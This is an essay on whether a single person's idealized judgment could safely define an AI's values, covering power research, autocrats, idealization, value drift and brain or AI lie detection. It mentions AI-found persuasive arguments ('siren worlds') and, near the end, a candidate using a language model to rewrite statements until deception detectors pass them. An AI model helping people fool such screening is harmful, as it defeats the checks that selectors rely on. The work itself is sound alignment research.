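One influential study reported that people who felt powerful were worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by the large project Many Labs 3 in 2016, which found no evidence of the effect. FORRT's *Power Posing* lists two failed replications and one mixed result for the idea that standing in an expansive posture has effects like those of power. In one of the failed replications, the posture made people feel less powerful.

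Priming with words has had poor results elsewhere too. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues tried to reproduce a classic 1979 result in which exposure to hostile words made people judge others as more hostile. They failed, and advised other researchers to stop looking for the effect with such methods. Chen and colleagues used word cues in the first of their three studies, so that study now looks weaker than it did in 2001. The professor's chair is a different method, but neither method gave anyone real power.

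Remembering power may not feel like having it. Mead and colleagues note that people who recalled a powerful moment had higher self-esteem afterwards, while people who were given actual power in Kipnis's experiment did not.

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, on whether temporary power makes people more or less helpful, generous and cooperative. On average, they found no significant effect. Results did not differ significantly between studies that assigned people to powerful roles and studies that asked them to remember having power, so poor priming can't fully explain the lack of a significant average effect. Bendahan and colleagues may have found a large effect because power made selfishness more profitable in their study, which it does not do in many others.

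Visibility did seem to matter. Power made people kinder by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see the kind act, and less kind by 0.37 when nobody could, though the uncertainty range for the second effect just included zero. If this is right, power makes people care more about looking good, whereas we would expect the opposite if powerful people stopped needing approval. It would also mean that selectors can learn very little from a leader's public generosity.

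The result for unseen acts is shaky, however. For five of the 13 effects behind it, the published table lists a negative estimate beside a range centred on the same number but positive. If the ranges are right and the minus signs are mistakes, the simple average of the 13 effects is slightly positive. A more recent study, *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025), deliberately looked at behaviour that does not raise a person's status and, according to its title, found a result in power's favour.

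The experiments give little support to the idea that power makes people less kind on average. The evidence is better that people with more power take more when taking pays well. It is still unclear whether their underlying concern for others shrinks, and no laboratory experiment has given students anything like absolute power.

### Rulers

Some autocrats have come much closer to having that kind of power. If good people sometimes gained power and it usually left their motives intact, one might expect a fair number of countries to have done unusually well under autocrats.

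Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, estimated how fast income per person grew under each of 661 autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Growth was significantly above average under 3.3% of them, or about 22. If rulers made no difference, about 2.5%, or 17, would still reach that level by luck, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Significantly bad growth was much more common, at 6.8%.

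Rizio and Skali found that growth in the five or ten years after the successful autocrats took over was not significantly different from growth before, so these rulers seem mostly to have inherited economies that were already growing well. Growth did fall after the unsuccessful autocrats took over. High spending on health or education was no more common among autocrats than chance would predict.

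Economic growth is weak evidence of a ruler's benevolence, though. An entirely selfish ruler can benefit from growth if he owns much of the economy, and may need it to keep his job if his supporters can remove him. For this reason, Rizio and Skali treat their count of successful autocrats as an upper limit on the number of benevolent ones.

A lack of good results doesn't show that a ruler had bad motives, because a benevolent ruler can also fail. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and historians can argue about his motives without disputing the deaths. A kind autocrat might be incompetent, face a collapse in the price of the country's main export, or care more about something that growth figures don't measure. Even a kind and competent one might not stay in office long enough for anyone to distinguish the good results from luck. The study is better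 evidence that unchecked rulers rarely bring good results than that they have bad motives.

The measure is also very noisy. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, found that average growth during a leader's time in office is "largely useless" for estimating what the leader contributed. Using their own method, they found that few leaders of any kind had a clear effect on growth. This makes it hard to tell which autocrats were good or bad, even if bad ones are more common overall.

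Autocrats are not a random sample of people, either. Many took power by force and kept it by doing things a kind person would refuse to do. We therefore can't use their records to separate the three claims attributed to Acton, or to tell what the same power would have done to a kidney donor.

It may matter more whether anyone can stop the ruler. The University of Chicago Harris School's *Personalist Penalty* describes research by Christopher Blattman and others on 179 countries from 1960 to 2010. Autocracies had worse economic growth than democracies mainly when they were "personalist", meaning that one person dominated. Autocracies with strong parties, legislatures or armies that limited the leader grew about as fast as democracies. Again, the leaders who get rid of such limits may be worse people to begin with. But a design that trusts one person has no party or legislature to limit that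 person unless someone builds in an equivalent.

### Power without subjects

The virtual person in Christiano's 2012 proposal commands nobody, earns nothing, and cannot be overthrown. All they do is think and report a value function, so some of what makes rulers behave badly is missing. A dictator who fears a coup, for example, has reasons to jail people whom a secure one would leave alone, and a dictator who expects to lose power soon has a reason to steal quickly.

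Sturm and Antonakis define power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others. The virtual person has both if an AI will carry out their conclusions, even though they never give an order. They may also feel powerful, which could be enough to produce the effects of power. In a meta-analysis of 245 samples published in Chinese, Wei and Jiao (2025) found that how powerful people felt explained their behaviour better than how much power they held.

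The effect of power may also depend on what the person feels powerful over. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and blames only the former for antisocial behaviour. On this view, the virtual person's almost complete control over their own surroundings would be harmless. Their only power over others comes from what they write in the value function, so the danger would depend on how much they thought about that power during the process.

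Flattery mostly disappears because there are no courtiers seeking jobs. The copies have little to gain by flattering the original, although they may sincerely share a high opinion of him. Something like flattery could return, as with the siren worlds, if the virtual person uses software to search for convincing arguments or plans.

The real person is much more exposed. Once the choice became public, people from heads of state to old classmates would have a reason to please them. Selectors could deal with this by collecting the data on every finalist before choosing one. The virtual person would then start out as someone who had never been powerful, and the AI's goal would not depend on what later happened to the real person. This would not work for versions of HCH that keep learning from Hugh's answers, since Hugh would be answering questions while many people were trying to win his favor.

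Lack of correction is still a problem for the virtual person, and may be worse than it is for a dictator. A dictator who ruins the harvest can find out that people are starving. The virtual person's decisions take effect only after the deliberation ends, so they can't discover mistakes by seeing bad results. Copies of the virtual person can point out slips, but they start with the same blind spots, and the virtual person can stop consulting any copy that becomes tiresome. A designer could supply a library of other people's objections, but nobody could make the virtual person take them seriously.

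Temptation survives as well, but some kinds matter less than they would for a real ruler. Suppose the future can support ten billion people in comfort, and the virtual person reserves a million people's share for the original. That is outrageous, but it takes only 0.01% of the total. Someone with quite a low *w* might take it and then leave everything else to other people, because they would have nothing more to gain. In a rich enough world, greed can therefore be satisfied with a fairly small share of the resources. Wanting to be admired by everybody, or wanting everybody to live by one's own principles, is much more dangerous because it can be satisfied only by shaping other people's lives. Selectors should therefore worry more about a candidate who can't bear disagreement than about one who enjoys luxury.

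In Bendahan's experiments, participants made harmful choices more often when the loss was spread over more people. The virtual person could spread a loss over billions of people they will never meet, and might not feel that a small injustice to each is an injustice.

A person who wants something and has time to think of reasons can justify themselves even without subjects or income. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way. The economists Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval asked people what would be fair in several money games, had them play a week later, and then asked again. According to their abstract, quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, people adjusted their principles to their actions just as much as their actions to their principles. Most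 of the change in principles came from people who had behaved selfishly and had the stronger bargaining position.

The virtual person has not yet done anything selfish that they need to excuse, which gives some protection against self-serving reasoning. But they can see what they stand to gain, and may start to find moral theories that favor them more persuasive than they should. Centuries of thought might expose this bias or entrench it, depending on how idealization works.

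Keeping the person from knowing that anyone will act on the answer would weaken most of these effects. HCH already does this for copies deep in the tree, but a virtual person with centuries to think would probably guess why someone had given them a huge computer and asked for a value function. Someone who thinks they are doing a thought experiment is less tempted, but they also have less reason to check whether their answer would hurt anybody.

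## Would idealization preserve the person's altruism?

Idealizing someone can mean giving them more information and more time to think. It can also mean changing their character, for example by removing any tendency to favour themselves. The second kind of idealization would make a selfish person impartial. The one-person proposals use the first kind, so any altruism at the end must come from the original person or from something that happened to them during the process.

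### Ideal judges

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth suggested that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact and can picture them all vividly. The observer is also consistent, has no special interest in or feelings about particular people, and is otherwise a normal human being. For example, having a painful hip could not lead such an observer to favour hip replacements.

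If a designer could idealize people in this way, selectors would hardly need to look for an altruist. A candidate with a *w* of 0.05 would become an observer with a *w* of 1, because Firth's definition rules out caring more about oneself than about a stranger. But someone who cares about nobody, including themselves, is also impartial. Firth relies on the observer's otherwise normal psychology to supply some concern for people, so a psychopath would be unsuitable.

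The designer would also have to define impartiality precisely enough for an AI. Nobody knows which part of the virtual person in Christiano's 2012 recipe to edit so that they stop favoring themselves. A designer who could write impartial concern as mathematics might not need to rely on a person's judgment.

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton idealized people without making them impartial. Brandt (1979) held that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. For Railton (1986), what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, but is dehydrated and would be made worse by it. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

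Lonnie wanted to feel better all along, and the information only changed how he should go about it. Railton's account of moral rightness counts everyone's interests equally, but he had to add that as a separate requirement because being well informed doesn't guarantee it.

### Caligula with all the facts

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the facts, reasons without error, and has no wish that conflicts with his cruelty. Sharon Street (2009), in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, accepted that such a person makes no mistake by his own standards. More thought would only make him better at torture. If selectors used him in Christiano's recipe, he would report a value function that gave the highest scores to the worst futures.

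Street also stressed that the imaginary Caligula would be very unlike a real human being. The historical Caligula probably had friends, fears and some wish for people to like him, and reflecting on these might have weakened his cruelty. So the imaginary case doesn't settle what would happen to a real person with mixed motives, though selectors couldn't count on reflection having this effect.

Some people doubt that even the imaginary Caligula is possible. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* questions the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He has no facts wrong, but most people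 feel sure he is making a mistake. If such mistakes exist, a very intelligent being might notice them, and Caligula's cruelty might be one. The essay grants that the claim it questions may still be true. And even if cruelty is a mistake, Caligula would correct it only if he cared to.

Idealization could increase altruism more in ordinary people, because they already care about strangers they can picture. Someone about to spend $10,000 on a piano might give the money away instead if they pictured the children it could save. Suppose a candidate gives a stranger's welfare a weight of 0.4 when they can picture the stranger, and 0.02 when the stranger is a number in a report. Vivid information about everyone could raise the lower weight to 0.4. It would not change the weight for somebody who started at zero in both cases.

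Vividness can also do harm. An honest official may stay honest partly by not dwelling on what a bribe would buy, and Brandt's therapy would make them dwell on it. Gibbard similarly objected to Brandt that picturing a fact vividly can change what people want without making them more rational.

Some versions of idealization, including Yudkowsky's CEV, also consider what sort of person someone wishes they were. A woman who is ashamed of enjoying her colleague's failures would lose her spite. By the same rule, a man who thinks his pity for strangers is a weakness would lose it. Selectors should therefore ask candidates what they would like to change about themselves, and worry about anyone who wants to be tougher.

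### Too many idealized selves

David Sobel (1994) doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. To compare two lives properly, you need to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives. Nobody who remembers being a banker can experience what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known anything else. The idealized person could live the lives one at a time, forgetting each before the next, and then recover all the memories at once, but there is little reason to expect them to judge calmly afterward.

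Connie Rosati (1995) added that what a life is like depends on the personality of whoever lives it. Someone able to appreciate every kind of life would need a personality very different from yours, and it isn't clear why that person's preferences should decide what is good for you. Selectors might not mind if idealization turned the candidate into a different person, as long as that person was still an altruist. But they chose the candidate using evidence about the original person, which might not apply to the idealized one.

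Sobel also worried that a fully informed self might see your actual life as you would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead. This worry matters more for altruism, because an altruist who had become that much more capable might feel the same about everybody and sincerely conclude that replacing us would be kindest.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines meeting a fully informed version of himself, which he thinks would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of tiny machines computing something that he can't understand and that probably isn't conscious. He would prefer a world of happy puppies, but his idealized self says that would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone mad. Selectors would be no better able to tell, and under most designs they would never talk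 to the idealized person.

The order of events could matter too. Carlsmith considers a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A process that gives an altruist full information would seem to include reading it. If she read it in the third year of her deliberation, she might spend the rest working out what an egoist should want, but if she first spent three centuries thinking about other people, the novel might bore her. If so, there is no single answer to what she would conclude until someone specifies the order.

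The candidate could choose the procedure in advance, but people can be wrong about what is safe for them to read. Leaving the choice to the idealized self is worse, because almost any process can produce someone who approves of it. The converted egoist, for example, thinks the novel opened her eyes. For the same reason, asking the virtual person at the end whether they were still good would prove very little.

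Some of this disagreement between possible selves would be minor. A kind person's idealized selves might differ about puppies and tiny machines, but few would want to torture cats. An AI could estimate what many versions of the candidate would conclude after reading different books in different orders, and be more cautious where they disagreed. That would reduce the influence of reading order, but it wouldn't protect against an argument that nearly every version found convincing.

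### One long deliberation or many short ones

*Value drift* is a gradual change in what a person cares about that they would not have endorsed beforehand. Small changes can add up over a long deliberation. Suppose a candidate's *w* starts at 0.5 and changes at random by about 0.01 each year. Random changes partly cancel, so the typical total change grows only with the square root of time. It is 0.1 after 100 years and 0.5 after 2,500 years, by which point there is about a one-in-six chance that the candidate no longer cares about strangers at all.

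Drift is much less dangerous if something pulls people back. If the candidate also reversed 2% of their accumulated drift each year, the typical change would never exceed about 0.05, however long they thought. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether real people experience such a pull over centuries. In ordinary life, family, friends and the people one helps may provide part of it, and the virtual person could lose all of them on the first day.

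A deliberator who expects to drift has a reason to restrain their later selves. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version of Parfit's man whose preferences change at midnight. He arranges an agonizing operation for Tuesday, then regrets it when Tuesday comes, so his earlier and later selves are in conflict. The virtual person could keep copies of themselves from the first day and wake one every decade to approve or reject what the older self had become. That would catch a slide into selfishness, but it might also block real learning, because a fresh copy would have only a short time to follow an argument that took 300 years to develop. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare a similar task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

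Having other people to talk to might also help. *Human-AI Safety*, an index of posts about safety problems in people, begins with two that Wei Dai wrote in December 2018. Dai, who has long written about AI and decision theory, suggested keeping idealized people in a familiar and supportive virtual environment with other humans, to protect them from manipulation and from situations too strange for them to judge well. One reader preferred to trust people who were in the relevant situation over people who reasoned about it from somewhere safe. Christiano replied that idealized people could choose whatever experiences they thought would improve their views. But they might refuse the horrible ones. Someone judging whether torture is ever acceptable would probably refuse to be waterboarded, even though they might learn a lot from it.

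Dai also pointed out that a selfish idealized person might favour their idealized self over the original. Similarly, an altruist who had met only virtual people for 800 years might give those people's interests far more weight than those of the eight billion strangers outside. Any test that looked only for selfishness would miss this mistake, because the altruist would still be making sacrifices for others.

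HCH mostly avoids drift, because no copy of Hugh thinks for longer than an afternoon, but a bad answer can still travel up the tree. Suppose that each copy asks *b* further questions, that the tree has *d* levels below the top, that a copy makes a serious mistake with probability *e*, and that the copy above passes on a mistake with probability *p*. The average number of mistakes that reach the top is

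*e* × (1 + *bp* + (*bp*)² + … + (*bp*)ᵈ).

With ten questions per copy and five levels, the tree contains 111,111 copies. If one in 10,000 makes a serious mistake, there are about 11 mistakes in the tree. If each copy catches nine in ten of the mistakes it receives, an average of 0.0006 reach the top. If each catches half, the average is 0.4, and if they catch none, all 11 reach the top. Adding levels greatly increases the average when *bp*, the number of questions each copy asks times the fraction of mistakes it misses, is above 1.

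Wrong but persuasive arguments would be the hardest mistakes to catch, because whatever convinced one Hugh will probably convince the Hugh above him. Dai suspects that human judgment resembles machine-learning systems that work well on familiar inputs and fail badly on unfamiliar ones. If so, people behave sensibly in only a small range of possible situations, and a thorough search for good arguments may take them outside it. As with the siren worlds, even an AI that sincerely tried to help Hugh find out what he valued could instead find whatever he was least able to resist.

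One of Dai's readers argued that gut feelings are the safeguard, because most people would instinctively feel they should stop if a grand theory implied that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age. Dai replied that instincts come from narrow experience too, and are not much use for deciding, for example, whether someone may switch off a computer game in which apparently conscious creatures have evolved. He later suggested that instinct and explicit reasoning should check each other. HCH may weaken that check because it splits problems up, so the copy that works out how many people a policy would affect may never learn that the policy is to kill them.

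Moral enthusiasm can go too far. Dai thinks people gain status by outdoing each other in whatever their society happens to admire. In China, respect for parents became so extreme that people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make broth for a sick parent. This probably looked like moral progress to the people involved. Fifty copies of a devoted altruist, arguing together for a century, might compete in a similar way. The copies in HCH have less chance to compete because they never meet as a group.

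### People who already reflect a lot

Nobody has thought for 800 years, but some people study ethics for a living, and their behavior is some evidence of what long reflection does. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields at American universities. About 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 45% of professors outside philosophy. The ethicists were also no better overall at behavior such as voting, answering students' emails or keeping in touch with their mothers. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that recent specialist books on ethics were about 50% more likely to be missing from libraries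 than similar books on other parts of philosophy.

When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved much like the other professors, except that they reported eating less meat.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reflection makes people good. It is a little less discouraging for selectors, because the AI would act on the virtual person's conclusions, and the American ethicists did reach stricter conclusions about meat. The virtual person would only have to write down that eating meat is wrong, without having to give it up as a professor would. But people who already objected to eating meat may have been more likely to become ethicists, so we can't tell from the survey whether studying ethics changed anyone's mind.

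In an experiment, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to read and discuss an article about either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group thought that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards in the meat group, and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The researchers later got similar results with other classes.

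So an hour or so of reading and discussion can change what people do as well as what they say, at least for a while. But the students read an article that argued for one side, so the study is as much evidence that a good argument can persuade people as that reflection improves them. A class that read a clever defence of selfishness might have changed in the opposite direction. For the virtual person, a lot would depend on which arguments they came across and who selected them.

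A different line of research once suggested that thinking makes people less generous. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak (2012) found that players in a Public Goods Game contributed more when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait. If people are generous by instinct and selfish on reflection, centuries of thought could make an altruist more selfish.

In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments under a preregistered plan. Across all participants, the hurried players contributed 0.4 percentage points less than the others, whereas in the original data they contributed 8.6 points more. About two-thirds of the hurried players had missed the deadline. Excluding everyone who broke the time limits produced a 10-point difference in the original direction, but this was probably a selection effect. People who naturally decide fast may also be more generous,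 and the exclusion left only fast deciders in the hurried group. A few seconds' thought therefore seems to have little effect on generosity. This removes one reason to fear reflection, but it is almost no evidence about what a lifetime of reflection would do.

### If everyone would agree in the end

These worries would matter much less if reflection led nearly everyone to the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought it would. On that view, even a global dictator would eventually work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly bring it about.

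Forethought's essay argues that this is unlikely. People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but those things are useful for almost any purpose. Two people who agree on curing diseases may disagree completely about what healthy people should then do for a billion years. People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. The virtual person would face no such pressure. Finally, people have not reflected for very long, and their views may move further apart as they reflect more, just as two people who walk in any direction from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but may not be after 100 miles.

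The essay then considers whether there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. If there are, careful thinkers might all discover them, but the truths could be so strange that people would not want to act on them, or would avoid learning them. If there aren't, people have no such truths to converge on. Even two people who ended up wanting as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on exactly which experiences were happiest and what kind of brain produced them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse think shared human nature is far too weak to make people agree on such details.

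They also doubt that wealth would make up for the lack of agreement. Greed for comforts may be easy to satisfy in a rich enough world, but someone might want a thousand happy copies of themselves, then a million, or ever more shrines to their own image. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. Many may plan to give later, so the figure is weak evidence about their final intentions, but it doesn't suggest that people automatically become generous once they have more than they need.

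Carlsmith's 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* calls strong convergence a "convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He notes that some people who expect it of humans reject it for AIs. They argue that an AI would start with a tangle of conflicting impulses, and that how it sorted them out would depend on accidents, because experience corrects false beliefs but not strange desires. Human motives are also a tangle, and although people are more like each other than like AIs, nobody has shown that they are alike enough to converge. Even egoists with identical characters don't converge, because each wants what is best for themselves.

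Altruists can also end up wanting very different outcomes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Today both would pay for the hospital's vaccines. But Carlsmith observes that if they controlled the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss, while the negative utilitarian would be content with an empty one. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of the San Francisco Bay Area and then split toward opposite destinations. Selectors see how candidates behave in situations like the vaccine choice, where the theories agree.

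One reader objected that if other people's values were as threatening as Carlsmith's argument implies, each of us should regret ordinary population growth, since it adds people who don't share our values. But population growth doesn't give anyone control of everything. Carlsmith says that much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent with unlimited power, and that human societies rely partly on never finding out what any one person would do with it. He also thinks that many people's idealized selves would do far better than an AI with arbitrary goals.

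MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about partial agreement. If even a small minority came to hold the right values, they could trade with everyone else. For example, a group that wanted an ordinary human utopia could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a group with grander plans. Putting one person in charge would leave most people with nothing to trade, so a minority with better values could not bargain for any part of the universe unless that person chose to share.

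We would also have to choose between two kinds of altruist. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish people who want to do whatever turns out to be best from people who want particular good things, such as an end to poverty. A candidate of the first kind is easier to correct, but if a long argument convinced them that tiny machines mattered more than people, they would choose the machines. Someone who loves people is more likely to refuse, but also more likely to miss something important, such as the suffering of creatures they find hard to love. The earlier definition of a reliable altruist, as someone who cares about others for their own sake, fits the second kind better.

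In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, a participant describes two groups of people who both want to avoid obvious catastrophes but disagree about what would make a future great. One group thinks that it must keep recognisably human values, while the other thinks that it must be radically different and perhaps belong to some other kind of being. If selectors had two equally altruistic finalists, one from each group, they would have to choose between the two futures themselves or pick at random.

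## Could brain measures, AI or simulation verify a person's motives?

Selectors choosing between two kinds of altruist would first want to check that both finalists really are altruists. People can control what they say and much of what they do, so selectors might look for evidence that is harder to control, such as brain activity or the behaviour of a simulated copy.

### Ruling out the worst people

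In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) wanted to use this kind of evidence to keep dangerous people out of power. By malevolence they mean high levels of the "dark tetrad", which adds sadism to the three dark triad traits. People high in one of these traits tend to be high in the others, and to be less altruistic and honest. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are their main examples.

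The most dangerous people may also be the hardest to recognise. People are usually diagnosed because they have committed a crime or their lives are going badly, and a cruel person with good self-control may avoid both. A standard checklist for psychopathy includes impulsiveness as well as cruelty and lack of guilt, so a calm, patient psychopath scores lower than a reckless one. Althaus and Baumann consider the calm one more dangerous. Experienced judges of people also make mistakes. Churchill once said he didn't think he was wrong to trust Stalin, though he recognised that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler.

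A clever person can lie in an interview and charm or bribe the friends who give references, so Althaus and Baumann called for "manipulation-proof" measures. They suggested research on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. A scan might show that someone feels pleasure, or no distress, when they see another person in pain. But researchers need known psychopaths to calibrate such a test, and most of those they can find are people who got caught.

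Two of the uses they had in mind resemble the selectors' problem. One was screening the first people whose brains are copied onto a computer. The other was screening the person whose feedback guides the AI in iterated distillation and amplification, a training scheme of Christiano's closely related to HCH. They also saw risks that a government could use the test to brand its opponents as psychopaths, and that the test could penalise people for traits they never chose or acted on. Any imperfect test would also condemn some harmless people and clear some dangerous ones.

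When Althaus and others wrote *What is malevolence?*, a later essay on the subject, no manipulation-proof measure existed. They considered questionnaires nearly useless when the stakes are high, because the people who cheat on them are probably the more worrying ones. People can be surprisingly frank when nothing is at stake. In a dataset of more than 37,000 people, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them.

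Ruling out malevolence is still easier than establishing altruism. One proven act of torture is strong evidence of malevolence, but no single kind act shows that someone would stay kind with unlimited power. Malevolence is also much more common than the degree of altruism selectors want, which affects what a test result means. The later essay cites a pooled estimate that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. If a test correctly classifies 80% of psychopaths and 80% of everyone else, only 1.2% of the people who pass will be psychopaths. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic enough for the role, only 0.4% of those who pass an equally accurate test for that altruism will qualify.

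The first test would leave selectors mostly with ordinary people, who are neither cruel nor especially altruistic, but also with many fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, another essay Althaus co-wrote, says that the followers of fanatical movements are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and that fanatics may still endorse their values after idealization. The post *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* raises the worry that malevolent people may do so too.

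The essay on fanaticism includes a survey of 1,084 people in several countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents thought that we should create hell if it didn't exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% held all three views. Some of these people may be generous to everyone they don't consider evil, and would do well on most tests of kindness. An AI that followed their conclusions might create such a hell, so selectors should ask every candidate about punishment.

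### Scanning for lies and selfishness

Most research on reading motives from the brain has been about lying. *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, a 2017 review, notes that fMRI studies often claimed at least 90% accuracy in detecting lies, but tested willing, fairly relaxed participants in controlled conditions. In many such studies, the experimenter also tells people when to lie, which removes most of the usual reasons for lying.

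Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, let 33 participants decide for themselves whether to lie. Each participant saw two ways of dividing money with a partner, such as $10 for the participant and $7 for the partner, or the reverse. The partner could not see the amounts and had to rely on the participant's message about which option would pay the partner more. Participants lied about 55% of the time.

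For each person, a program trained on the other participants' scans then compared two averaged scans, and it correctly identified the one from that person's lies for 26 of the 33 people. It did much worse with single messages. Given one lie and one honest message, it would pick out the lie about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers also ran a second game with the same payoffs, in which participants only told their partner which option they preferred. Nobody could lie in this game, but the program separated selfish choices from generous ones about as well as it had separated lies from honest messages. Much of the signal it detected was therefore common to lying and selfishness. When Lee and colleagues removed this shared signal, the program could tell lies from merely selfish choices 53% of the time.

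The lie detector reacted to selfish choices that people were already making, which the experimenters could see by reading the messages. Selectors might welcome a detector of selfishness, but they need one that can predict a choice the candidate has never faced.

Kim and Kim (2021), in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, came closer to the selectors' question. They studied lies that benefit both the liar and someone else, so an altruist and an egoist might tell the same lie. They compared each person's brain activity during these lies with their activity during purely selfish and purely altruistic lies. The more the activity resembled the selfish pattern, the more selfish they took the motive to be. People with a more selfish pattern in one region also told the lies faster, which fits this interpretation. But there is no independent record of why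 those people lied, so it is hard to know how accurate the estimates are.

EEG is cheaper than fMRI, and researchers have tested it for lie detection with wearable headsets. Nicolescu, Adochiei and colleagues (2026), in *Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves*, used recordings of 27 people who each told the truth in one session and lied on instruction in another. Their program classified 66.7% of sessions correctly for people whose recordings were not in its training data. When the training data included recordings of the same people, a different program classified 99.94% of two-second stretches correctly. Nicolescu and colleagues warn that the second figure is an optimistic upper bound and shows very little about detecting lies in practice.

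Selectors could try to make a program familiar with the candidate by training it on recordings of her own brain activity. They could record her making true and false statements, such as that Paris is in France and that it is in Spain, and repeat this with a few hundred other facts. They would still have no examples of her pretending to care about strangers, unless they already knew when she was pretending.

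All these participants also had little reason to beat the test. Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011) found in *Lying in the scanner* that people trained in mental countermeasures could make fMRI lie detection far less accurate. An impostor who wanted the role could practise these countermeasures for years.

People who deceive themselves would not need any practice. *What is malevolence?* gives the example of Amy Carlson, a cult leader who usually believed that she was a deity called Mother God. At least twice, once in tears in front of her followers, she seems to have admitted that she was an ordinary human. The essay takes this as evidence that she was sincere the rest of the time. Narcissists of this kind may honestly believe that only they can save the world, and some see themselves as exceptionally caring. A role deciding what is good for everyone seems likely to attract them.

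To calibrate a brain test for this role, researchers would have to scan many people, give them enormous power, wait to see who abused it, and look for differences in the earlier scans. They could instead calibrate the test on kidney donors, whose brains differ on average from other people's, but it would then identify people who resemble kidney donors, and those people might still abuse power.

### What AI can learn from a person's words

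Computers are somewhat better than people at judging whether a text is truthful. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues in which 3,653 models averaged 74.4% accuracy at this task. People relying on intuition do barely better than chance.

The accuracy of AI lie detection varies a lot with the material. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes an earlier study in which AI did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and on opinions about friends, but was nearly 80% accurate on real trials. The trial result is encouraging because people in court have strong reasons to lie, but the AI may partly have recognised who was on trial, since a guilty defendant and an honest witness usually talk about different things. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tested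 language models on video and sound as well as text, notes that signs of lying differ between people and cultures, which makes it hard to apply a detector to anyone new.

A candidate in 2026 could also write a statement about why she cares for strangers, run it through the available detectors, and have a language model rewrite it until every detector accepts it. Selectors would do better to analyse old letters and emails, or conversations held in a room without a computer.

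Language models can also estimate personality. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) gave Facebook users' status updates to language models and compared the models' ratings with the users' own questionnaire scores. The average correlation across five broad traits was 0.29. In a second study with Moran Cerf, a chatbot that steered the conversation towards personality reached a correlation of about 0.44. Since both studies treated self-ratings as correct, a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes about themselves.

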